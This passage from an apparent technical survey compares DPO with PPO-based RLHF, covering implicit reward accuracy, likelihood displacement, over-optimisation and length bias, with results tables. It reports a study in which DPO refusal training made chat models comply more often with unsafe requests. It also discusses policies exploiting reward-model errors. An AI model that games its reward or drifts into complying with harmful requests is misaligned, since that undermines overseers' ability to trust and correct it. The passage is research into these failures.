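| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate on average on the dataset used for training. On other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate on average in all nine combinations of model and training data, by between 1.0 and 4.9 points. But when Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, its implicit reward was about a point more accurate on two of the five other datasets.

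Lin and colleagues also tested changes in prompts and responses separately, since other datasets can differ in either or both. To change the prompts, they trained Gemma 2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the same prompts and replaced the responses with ones from Llama 3 models. The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in both cases.

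However, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. They built difficult pairs of responses in chat, safety, mathematics and programming. In the chat pairs, for example, GPT-4o wrote both responses, one with a factual error inserted. They also varied length and formatting to test whether a reward model would choose a wrong answer because it looked better. They tested 13-billion-parameter DPO models and explicit reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, trained on the same preference datasets.

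| Training data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward was more accurate with all four training datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of the same DPO models without subtracting the reference model's log-probability, which is 6 to 14 points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model explains the implicit reward's advantage. Subtracting its log-probability does matter for a model trained with it, because a raw log-probability also reflects length and how common the wording is. But an explicit model needs no such correction, so this doesn't explain why the implicit reward is more accurate than an explicit model.

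The subject matter may explain more of the disagreement. Three of RM-Bench's four areas are not ordinary chat, whereas most of the datasets Lin and colleagues used contain conversations or summaries. Which reward generalises better may depend on whether the test changes the wording or the subject.

### Hidden representations and individual tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The two differed only in how they computed the reward.

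A language model turns text into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation of the whole response, using learned weights. An implicit reward uses the representation at each position to predict the next token, then adds up the changes in the log-probabilities of the response's actual tokens.

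To find out how a training step on one pair affects the reward of another response, the researchers assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\;=\;\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $\bar y$ is the other response and $\bar x$ its prompt, $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt and response, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $g$ is a weight like the one in the DPO gradient. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. A response therefore gains reward if its representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either.

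Suppose the training pair labels "yes" as better than "no", and their representations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The difference between them is (2, 0). If "certainly" has the representation (0.9, 0.2), its inner product with this difference is 1.8, so its reward rises. If "nope" has (−0.8, 0.1), the product is −1.6, so its reward falls. The explicit reward model now gives "certainly" a higher reward than "nope", although neither word appeared in training.

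Training on "yes" and "no" does not help the implicit reward rank "certainly" against "nope". Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of output weights, and with one-token responses and fixed representations, training changes only the lists for "yes" and "no". The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" may change, because probabilities must add up to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore remain equal, and accuracy on "certainly" and "nope" stays at 50% however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove this for any set of one-token responses that did not appear in training.

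With longer responses, a training step that raises the implicit reward of one response can even lower the reward of a paraphrase, when it should raise both. If "yes" and "certainly" could both follow "the answer is", making one more likely there tends to make the other less likely. In real training the hidden representations also change, so these results needed an empirical test.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

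The simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, for example "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected responses expressed disagreement, for example "My judgement: no". Razin and colleagues trained four small language models on 80 prompts, then tested them with the same responses and with paraphrases. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked all the original responses correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit rewards were 100% accurate and the implicit rewards about 2%.

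An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward ranked almost every pair wrongly. The competition between tokens could explain this, and so could the choice of paraphrases. Half of the original rejected responses began with "My", and so did every paraphrase of a preferred response, so a model that had learned to penalize that opening would rank these pairs wrongly. Such a model would also be relying on individual tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

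The researchers then used more realistic data. They trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. To test the models on new subjects, the researchers used mathematics and programming pairs from RewardBench and more mathematics problems from RewardMATH.

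| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench programming | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Paraphrasing the responses lowered the accuracy of both rewards by between 6 and 7 points, while translating them lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test responses already express familiar kinds of content in new words, which would explain why the implicit reward was less accurate even on those. That is plausible, but it means the paraphrase and translation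 results add little separate support for their theory.

Training on mathematics gave clearer evidence. After training on 1,000 RewardMATH comparisons, the explicit and implicit rewards were both about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same subject in different wording, the explicit reward was 98.8% accurate and the implicit reward 51.5%. The implicit reward trained on general instructions had scored 73.7% on the same pairs. Training on RewardMATH seems to have taught the implicit reward how that dataset's correct solutions were written, which did not carry over to RewardBench.

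The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects fits the RM-Bench results, but it may not be dependable. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, and on RewardBench's reasoning section, which combines mathematics and programming, the explicit reward scored 83% and the implicit reward 72%. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the explicit reward averaged 63% across mathematics and programming, and the implicit reward 78%. Much of the difference between the studies is therefore in the explicit reward's scores.

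The amount of training data may be responsible. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 comparisons, with one pass for the explicit reward and two for DPO. Razin and colleagues made five passes through 2,000 comparisons, until both rewards fitted over 99% of the training pairs. The small dataset could also explain why only they found a large gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, since it contains fewer ways of wording a good answer. Repeating their experiment with progressively more data would test this.

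Razin and colleagues also ruled out two technical explanations for the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden representations of unfinished text, which might be misleading, but the gap remained when they trained explicit reward models on the representations at every position. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but the gap remained when they trained implicit rewards without a reference model.

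### Judging without being able to write

Another explanation is the generation-verification gap. Because the network that provides an implicit reward also generates text, learning to rank correct answers might seem to require learning to generate them.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if training multiplies the total probability of correct responses by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 2.7. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could do so fewer than three times in a billion and still rank all the answers correctly.

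The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. The researchers therefore trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. On 200 new networks of ten points, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward 98.0%. The researchers also had the model with the implicit reward generate a route for each network in the training and test sets, and none of the routes was correct.

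This task suits an implicit reward better than most. A route is wrong as soon as it uses a connection that doesn't exist or repeats a point, so a model can check it one token at a time. Every route also uses the same ten labels, so the test contains no unfamiliar words. The experiment shows that an implicit reward can be accurate even when correct responses are hard to write, but a summary or an argument may be harder to judge token by token.

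Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, used the generation-verification gap to explain why RLHF and online DPO produce better policies than offline DPO. The two positions are compatible on that question, because a model with an accurate implicit reward can still be a poor policy. For example, it can rank routes almost perfectly and still be unable to write one. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may explain differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF.

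The papers disagree about why explicit reward models rank held-out responses more accurately than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning a policy's Q-function. But ranking correct answers above incorrect ones does not require the exact Q-function for the true reward, because many rewards give the right order and some correspond to policies that are easy to learn. The route experiment is strong evidence that the generation-verification gap alone is not enough to make the implicit reward less accurate.

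The theory about tokens is another possible explanation for two of Swamy and colleagues' results. Online DPO brought almost no benefit when summaries were limited to two words, or when the reward was the number of words shared with a reference summary. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and a reward for shared words depends on exact wording. Relying on individual tokens should therefore do less harm than usual in both tasks. Neither group tested this explanation on the summarisation tasks, so their results don't establish which cause matters more there.

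### Using the implicit reward to label new responses

An implicit reward needs no additional network, so a DPO model can label its own responses for further training. Lin and colleagues compared such labels with those from an explicit reward model. They first trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. The model then wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and they used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the preferred and rejected pair for another round of DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

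| Source of labels | Before DPO | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Self-labelling improved the model by 1.0 point over two rounds, while labels from the explicit model improved it by 3.8. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a 1-point gain could be due to chance and is only weak evidence that the implicit reward helped.

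It is not obvious why self-labelling should help, since a DPO model is already the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. In the three-response example, suppose the optimal policy labels new pairs, choosing each response as often as its implicit reward predicts. If the next round of DPO keeps the original reference model, the policy is already at the minimum of the loss and does not change. If the round uses the latest policy as its reference, the new optimum is

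$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy after the first round and $\pi_1$ the policy after the second. The probability of C rises from 0.53 to 0.80, exactly as it would if the first round had used a $\beta$ of 0.05 instead of 0.1. In this idealised case, self-labelling adds no information about people's preferences and only weakens the KL penalty.

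Real training differs in two ways. The procedure always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the difference in score, which pushes the policy further than labels assigned in the predicted proportions would. Sampling also applies the implicit reward to responses that the original comparisons did not cover. This can improve the policy if the reward generalises to them, but otherwise it reinforces the reward's mistakes. An ordinary DPO run with a lower $\beta$ would be a useful control, because it would show how much of any gain comes from moving further from the reference model.

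The implicit reward can also score unfinished responses, because it is a sum over tokens. Beam search on a DPO model and reinforcement learning with DPO's token rewards both rely on this.

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order. Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models separated the two responses in held-out UltraFeedback pairs by an average of 1.01 standard deviations of the reward, compared with 0.81 for implicit ones. Policy-gradient methods learn slowly when the policy's responses all receive similar rewards, so an implicit reward could be a worse training signal than an explicit one with the same accuracy.

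### What the title's "reward model" means

The claim in DPO's title, that a language model is secretly a reward model, can be read as a mathematical identity or as a prediction about how well the model scores responses. The identity holds exactly even when the model scores them badly. For example, the small models that ranked 98% of the paraphrased answers wrongly were still the optimal policies for their own implicit rewards. At the ideal optimum, the implicit reward would also rank every response correctly.

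A trained model only approximates that optimum, so how well it scores responses depends on its training data and on the responses themselves. In the largest controlled comparison, an implicit reward was as accurate as an explicit one on data like its training set and about 3 points less accurate on other datasets. That is accurate enough to rank many responses, but the results on RewardMATH show that accuracy can be high on one dataset and no better than chance on another about the same subject.

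High accuracy on a benchmark also does not show that a reward is good for training. Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of four explicit reward models with the performance of the policies that PPO had trained on them. The correlation was 0.55 for accuracy on RM-Bench and 0.21 for accuracy on RewardBench, and neither was statistically significant. A DPO model that scores well on such a benchmark may therefore be a poor source of rewards for training another model.

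## Training records: where each method is stable and where it fails

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, called it stable and reported that it worked with almost no tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate and $\beta$. "Stable" can mean that the loss falls smoothly, that results don't depend much on the settings, or that the policy stays good as training continues. DPO's loss falls smoothly, but the policy can depend heavily on the settings and can get worse while the loss improves.

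### Noise in PPO's updates

PPO estimates its gradient from a sample of the policy's responses, and the estimate can be far off even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which lead to the same optimal policy as 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Before training, the policy generates them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient estimate for C's logit from one sampled response is the response's reward times the derivative of its log-probability with respect to that logit, which is 0.8 for C and −0.2 for A or B.

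| Sampled response | Estimate with no baseline | Estimate after subtracting the average reward of 5.07 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.00 | 0.014 |
| B | −1.02 | −0.006 |
| C | 4.16 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Standard deviation | 2.07 | 0.04 |

Subtracting a baseline, here the average reward, removes almost all the noise from the estimate without changing its average. With the baseline, PPO would need only three samples, instead of about 6,300, to bring the standard error down to 0.026, the size of the quantity it is estimating.

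Different prompts have different average rewards, so PPO uses a value network to estimate the baseline. But the value network must predict the rewards of a policy that keeps changing, and when its predictions are poor, much of the noise in the gradient estimates remains. PPO also trains on the responses its own policy generates, so one bad update can fill the next batch with bad responses.

PPO keeps four networks in memory and trains two of them, the policy and the value network, while DPO trains only the policy. A network being trained needs memory for gradients and optimiser state as well as weights, so the value network adds to PPO's memory use.

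Rafailov and colleagues used their derivation to explain PPO's instability. They argued that the policy gradient can have high variance unless $\beta\log Z(x)$ is subtracted from the reward, and that a value network that estimates this term may be hard to train. They concluded that DPO's implicit reward needs no baseline because the term is already subtracted from it.

In the example, $\beta\log Z$ is 5.103, and subtracting it reduces the standard deviation to 0.027, lower than when the average reward is subtracted. This makes it a good baseline, but the argument does little to explain why DPO's own training is smooth, because DPO never multiplies a reward by the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability and so doesn't need a baseline. PPO could use this baseline, but computing $Z$ remains impractical.

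### A smooth loss and what it leaves out

DPO's loss falls smoothly because the responses and labels stay fixed, and the only sampling noise comes from which pairs are in each batch. The weight on each pair never exceeds 1, so a badly misjudged pair can't dominate an update.

A lower loss usually means a better model in supervised training, but not in DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the preferred response's lead reaches 1. For DPO and SLiC, both the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models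 did better on both.

Here too, the loss can become low while the policy still favours the rejected response, as Yang and colleagues pointed out for poor reference models. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction".

### Learning rate, β and passes through the data

Early users found that DPO worked best with unusually low learning rates. In December 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it needed "weird hyperparameters", such as a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and perhaps special data. Nvidia's less successful DPO run had used $9\times10^{-6}$, 18 times higher. Low rates probably help because the loss sums changes in log-probability over the whole response. If training changes each token's log-probability by 0.05, the log-probability of a 300-token response changes by 15, which moves the implicit reward by 1.5 when $\beta=0.1$.

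Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested seven values of $\beta$ for each method and model size. A smaller $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference model, and win rates first rose and then fell as this distance grew. For their largest models, with 6.9 billion parameters, runs with loose constraints did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so a developer who kept only the model from the end of a full pass would have missed the best one. Lambert advised saving checkpoints frequently.

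These results do not show that PPO is the more tolerant method. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO's programming results depended heavily on tuning, and Starling's developers also described PPO's settings as hard to optimise. DPO runs take less compute, so developers can try more settings.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely. Suppose the preferred response loses 5 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 25. With $\beta=0.1$ the lead grows by 2, and the loss on a pair that started level falls from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the preferred response is about 150 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had gained 10 units and the rejected one had lost 10.

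Probabilities must add up to 1, so when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

An identity that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived in *From r to Q* explains part of the fall. Consider the average implicit reward of responses written by the reference model. Inverting a ratio changes the sign of its logarithm, so

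$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The right side is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the three-response example, it is −0.033 at the optimum. Any training that changes the policy, including PPO, therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's responses.

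Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. Those responses then resemble the reference model's own, so their average implicit reward should also become negative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed this on Reddit summaries, where the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average reward showed no clear trend and the reward for preferred responses stayed above zero.

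A modest fall in the log-probability of preferred responses can be correct. If the reference model writes all the pairs in the three-response example, then at the exact optimum the preferred responses have lost 0.30 units of log-probability on average and the rejected ones 0.36. Response A is often the preferred one because it is common and wins nearly half its comparisons, but it has the lowest reward and should become rarer. However, the identity covers only the average, so it cannot show whether the responses that gain probability are any good.

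### Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Pal and colleagues were among several groups that noticed the problem in early 2024. Razin and colleagues report that Pal's group linked it to pairs of responses with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes would turn one into the other. Other researchers blamed limited model capacity, long responses or the earlier fine-tuning.

To test whether displacement can occur without these complications, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

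| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred word's probability | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

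When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, it could go to their opposites. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO instead of DPO.

Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model computes probabilities. Each word's logit is the inner product of its output weights and the hidden representation of the prompt. Suppose the output weights are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden representation along the difference between their weights, (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2. Subtracting the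 weights of two similar words cancels the meaning they share, so the step need not preserve that meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden representations over the preferred and rejected responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance did not predict displacement, which counts against the explanation by Pal and colleagues.

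The score also depends on response length, because the inner products between representations are nearly always positive. If every token had the same representation, with norm 1, a preferred response of 50 tokens and a rejected one of 100 would score 2,500. Swapping the labels would give −5,000. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version of the score to filter data.

### When safety training reduced refusals

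Displacement did the most damage in an experiment meant to make models safer. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two responses to every prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred. After training, the models refused a smaller share of requests.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
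| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. The reward model's choices probably didn't cause the drop in refusals, because choosing at random gave similar results. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and the probability moved to answers that complied.

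Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but above that the refusal rate fell again. Human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement, even without filtering. Responses from the policy's own starting model may be too similar to each other, so they are not always safer to train on.

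### When displacement matters

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, because DPO has produced many good chat models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates first rose as preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after the decline passed a certain point.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a fall in a response's log-probability may do little harm. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 during DPO, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. A few tokens can therefore account for most of a response's fall while the rest change much less.

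Displacement is more likely to be harmful in mathematics, because only a few answers are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. Generated text can also break down altogether, as *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports from early attempts to teach a model new words with DPO, in which both responses in each pair became less likely.

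When DPO lowers the probability of a response, the lost probability sometimes goes to outputs that were already the most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this "squeezing" in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where the probability of already unlikely responses fell especially sharply.

### Remedies for displacement

The simplest remedies add a term for the preferred response to the DPO loss. One adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on that response. Another, Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that neither added term includes the rejected response's probability, so neither limits how far that probability falls.

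Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the combined probability of the two responses:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Each barred probability is an average per token (a geometric mean), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the preferred response gains what the rejected one loses. Their method, N-DPO, also normalises the DPO loss for length. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared the remedies. In the table, "wins" is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "skills" is the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

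| Training | Mistral-7B wins | Mistral-7B skills | Llama-3.1-8B wins | Llama-3.1-8B skills | OLMo-7B wins | OLMo-7B skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 18.2% | – | 18.8% | – | 4.5% | – |
| DPO | 23.7% | −2.8 | 21.7% | −3.3 | 9.0% | −1.6 |
| DPO + supervised term | 20.1% | +3.9 | 4.1% | +0.5 | 2.7% | −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2% | +0.8 | 15.9% | +1.4 | 4.4% | +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | −1.0 | 25.0% | +3.0 | 9.9% | +0.7 |

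N-DPO had the highest win rate of these methods on all three models, and its skills scores were better than plain DPO's. On Llama the win rate rose by 15% in relative terms, less than the 20% that Im and colleagues give in their abstract. Length normalisation without the penalty did less well.

DPOP and the supervised term protected skills in most cases, but they removed much or all of DPO's gain in win rate. Llama with the supervised term did far worse than before training. UltraFeedback's preferred responses came from other models, and training Llama to copy them may have replaced better behavior it already had. The supervised term helped in the refusal experiment, where the preferred responses came from the model itself.

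APO-up, which adds a bonus for making the preferred response more likely than it was at the start, greatly improved stability in the experiments with new words. For models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) proposes aiming most of the training pressure at the rejected response. The preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined under plain DPO, but stayed fairly steady under ACPO. An earlier remedy, DPO-Shift, reduced the decline but levelled off at about half of ACPO's gain.

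In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty in DPO's derivation. They prove that the same loss follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. If $t$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the response contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,t\log t$ to the penalty. That contribution is lowest when $t=1/e$, about 0.37. Unlike the full penalty, the partial penalty can fall below zero, because it leaves out the responses that gain the probability this one loses. The optimal policy for the partial objective therefore gives each response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

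The proof shows that the DPO loss permits displacement, but not that training must produce it, since the ordinary RLHF optimum fits the same loss. Pipano and colleagues replace $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides each log-ratio by $t$, which increases its effect as the response becomes rarer. With $\beta=0.1$ and the preferred response unchanged, the rejected response must lose 20 units of log-probability to produce a lead of 2 under DPO, but only about 2.2 under SquaredPO, so training can reach a low loss while changing the probabilities much less. They tested SquaredPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four passes over Reddit summaries, and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

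### Over-optimisation without an explicit reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model to measure over-optimisation in RLHF. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against the second model, and tracked the gold score. They confirmed that too much optimisation against an imperfect reward can reduce true quality.

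DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and its inventors wondered in 2023 whether a slight drop in performance late in training was the same problem. The experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it could have been. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. A formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted these results:

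$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the measured quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks when $\log d=a/b-1$. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the match shows that quality rises and falls in a similar way but provides little evidence about the cause.

PPO probably fails because it exploits the reward model's errors, and DPO because its loss doesn't determine the probabilities of unseen responses. To test whether training shifts probability to them, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task with three actions at each step. DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data, while the two sequences in the comparison became less likely.

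Larger models were less prone to over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same $\beta$, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO can therefore reduce over-optimisation, although Razin and colleagues found that it does not prevent displacement. Using a larger $\beta$ or stopping training earlier also limits the damage, but developers need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

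### Length

Preference data often favour longer responses, and DPO can amplify this bias. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small rise in every token's log-probability adds more to a long response than to a short one. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.02, a response with 100 more tokens gains 2 more in total. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which DPO models wrote longer and longer responses as training continued, even though their win rates stopped improving.

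Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating implicit reward to length for responses to held-out prompts. Length explained more of the variation in reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more for policies held close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest pattern in the data.

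Adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed how far the model could move from the reference model before its performance declined, and it may have made the decline worse. Close to the reference model, the penalised version had lower win rates than plain DPO. Training does not always make responses longer; in December 2023, for example, Eric Mitchell posted results in which they became shorter.

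### Fixed data, the loss and PPO

Displacement is possible because the loss constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, and it can continue because the data are fixed. In the refusal experiment, the model began to comply with unsafe requests, but no compliant answer it wrote after training began was labeled. In online DPO, such an answer would soon be paired with a refusal and labeled the worse of the two. A PPO update could have the same side effect on "Yes" as DPO, since it changes the same hidden representations. But PPO would then sample "Yes" more often, and an accurate reward model would give it a low reward.

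| Problem | Fixed data | Loss | Shared by PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's own responses become less likely on average | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, whenever the policy changes |
| Probability moves to bad responses | Nobody labels the responses that gain | Constrains only the difference within a pair | Possible, but new samples can correct it |
| Quality falls as training continues | Leave unseen responses undetermined | No finite best lead when labels are unanimous | Yes, through errors in the reward model |
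| Responses grow too long | Labels favour length | Adds up changes over tokens | Yes, if the reward model learns the same bias |
| Noisy gradients from sampled rewards | Avoid the problem | Needs no sampled rewards | PPO's own problem, which a baseline reduces |

Fresh responses help only if they are labeled accurately. A reward model that rates a polite but harmful answer as helpful would reinforce the displacement in both PPO and online DPO.

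## What released models use, and what their developers call it

The developers who publish the fullest training reports often use both DPO and reinforcement learning. Since late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its data and code along with its models, has trained three model families with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its reports give benchmark scores after each stage, so readers can see roughly what each added.

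### Early adoption

*Zephyr* (October 2023) describes one of DPO's first successes, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers built it on Mistral 7B and trained it with DPO on comparisons labelled by an AI system. It scored higher on MT-Bench than Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with PPO-based RLHF. GPT-4 graded the answers, and Zephyr's developers warned that GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and models trained on its own output.

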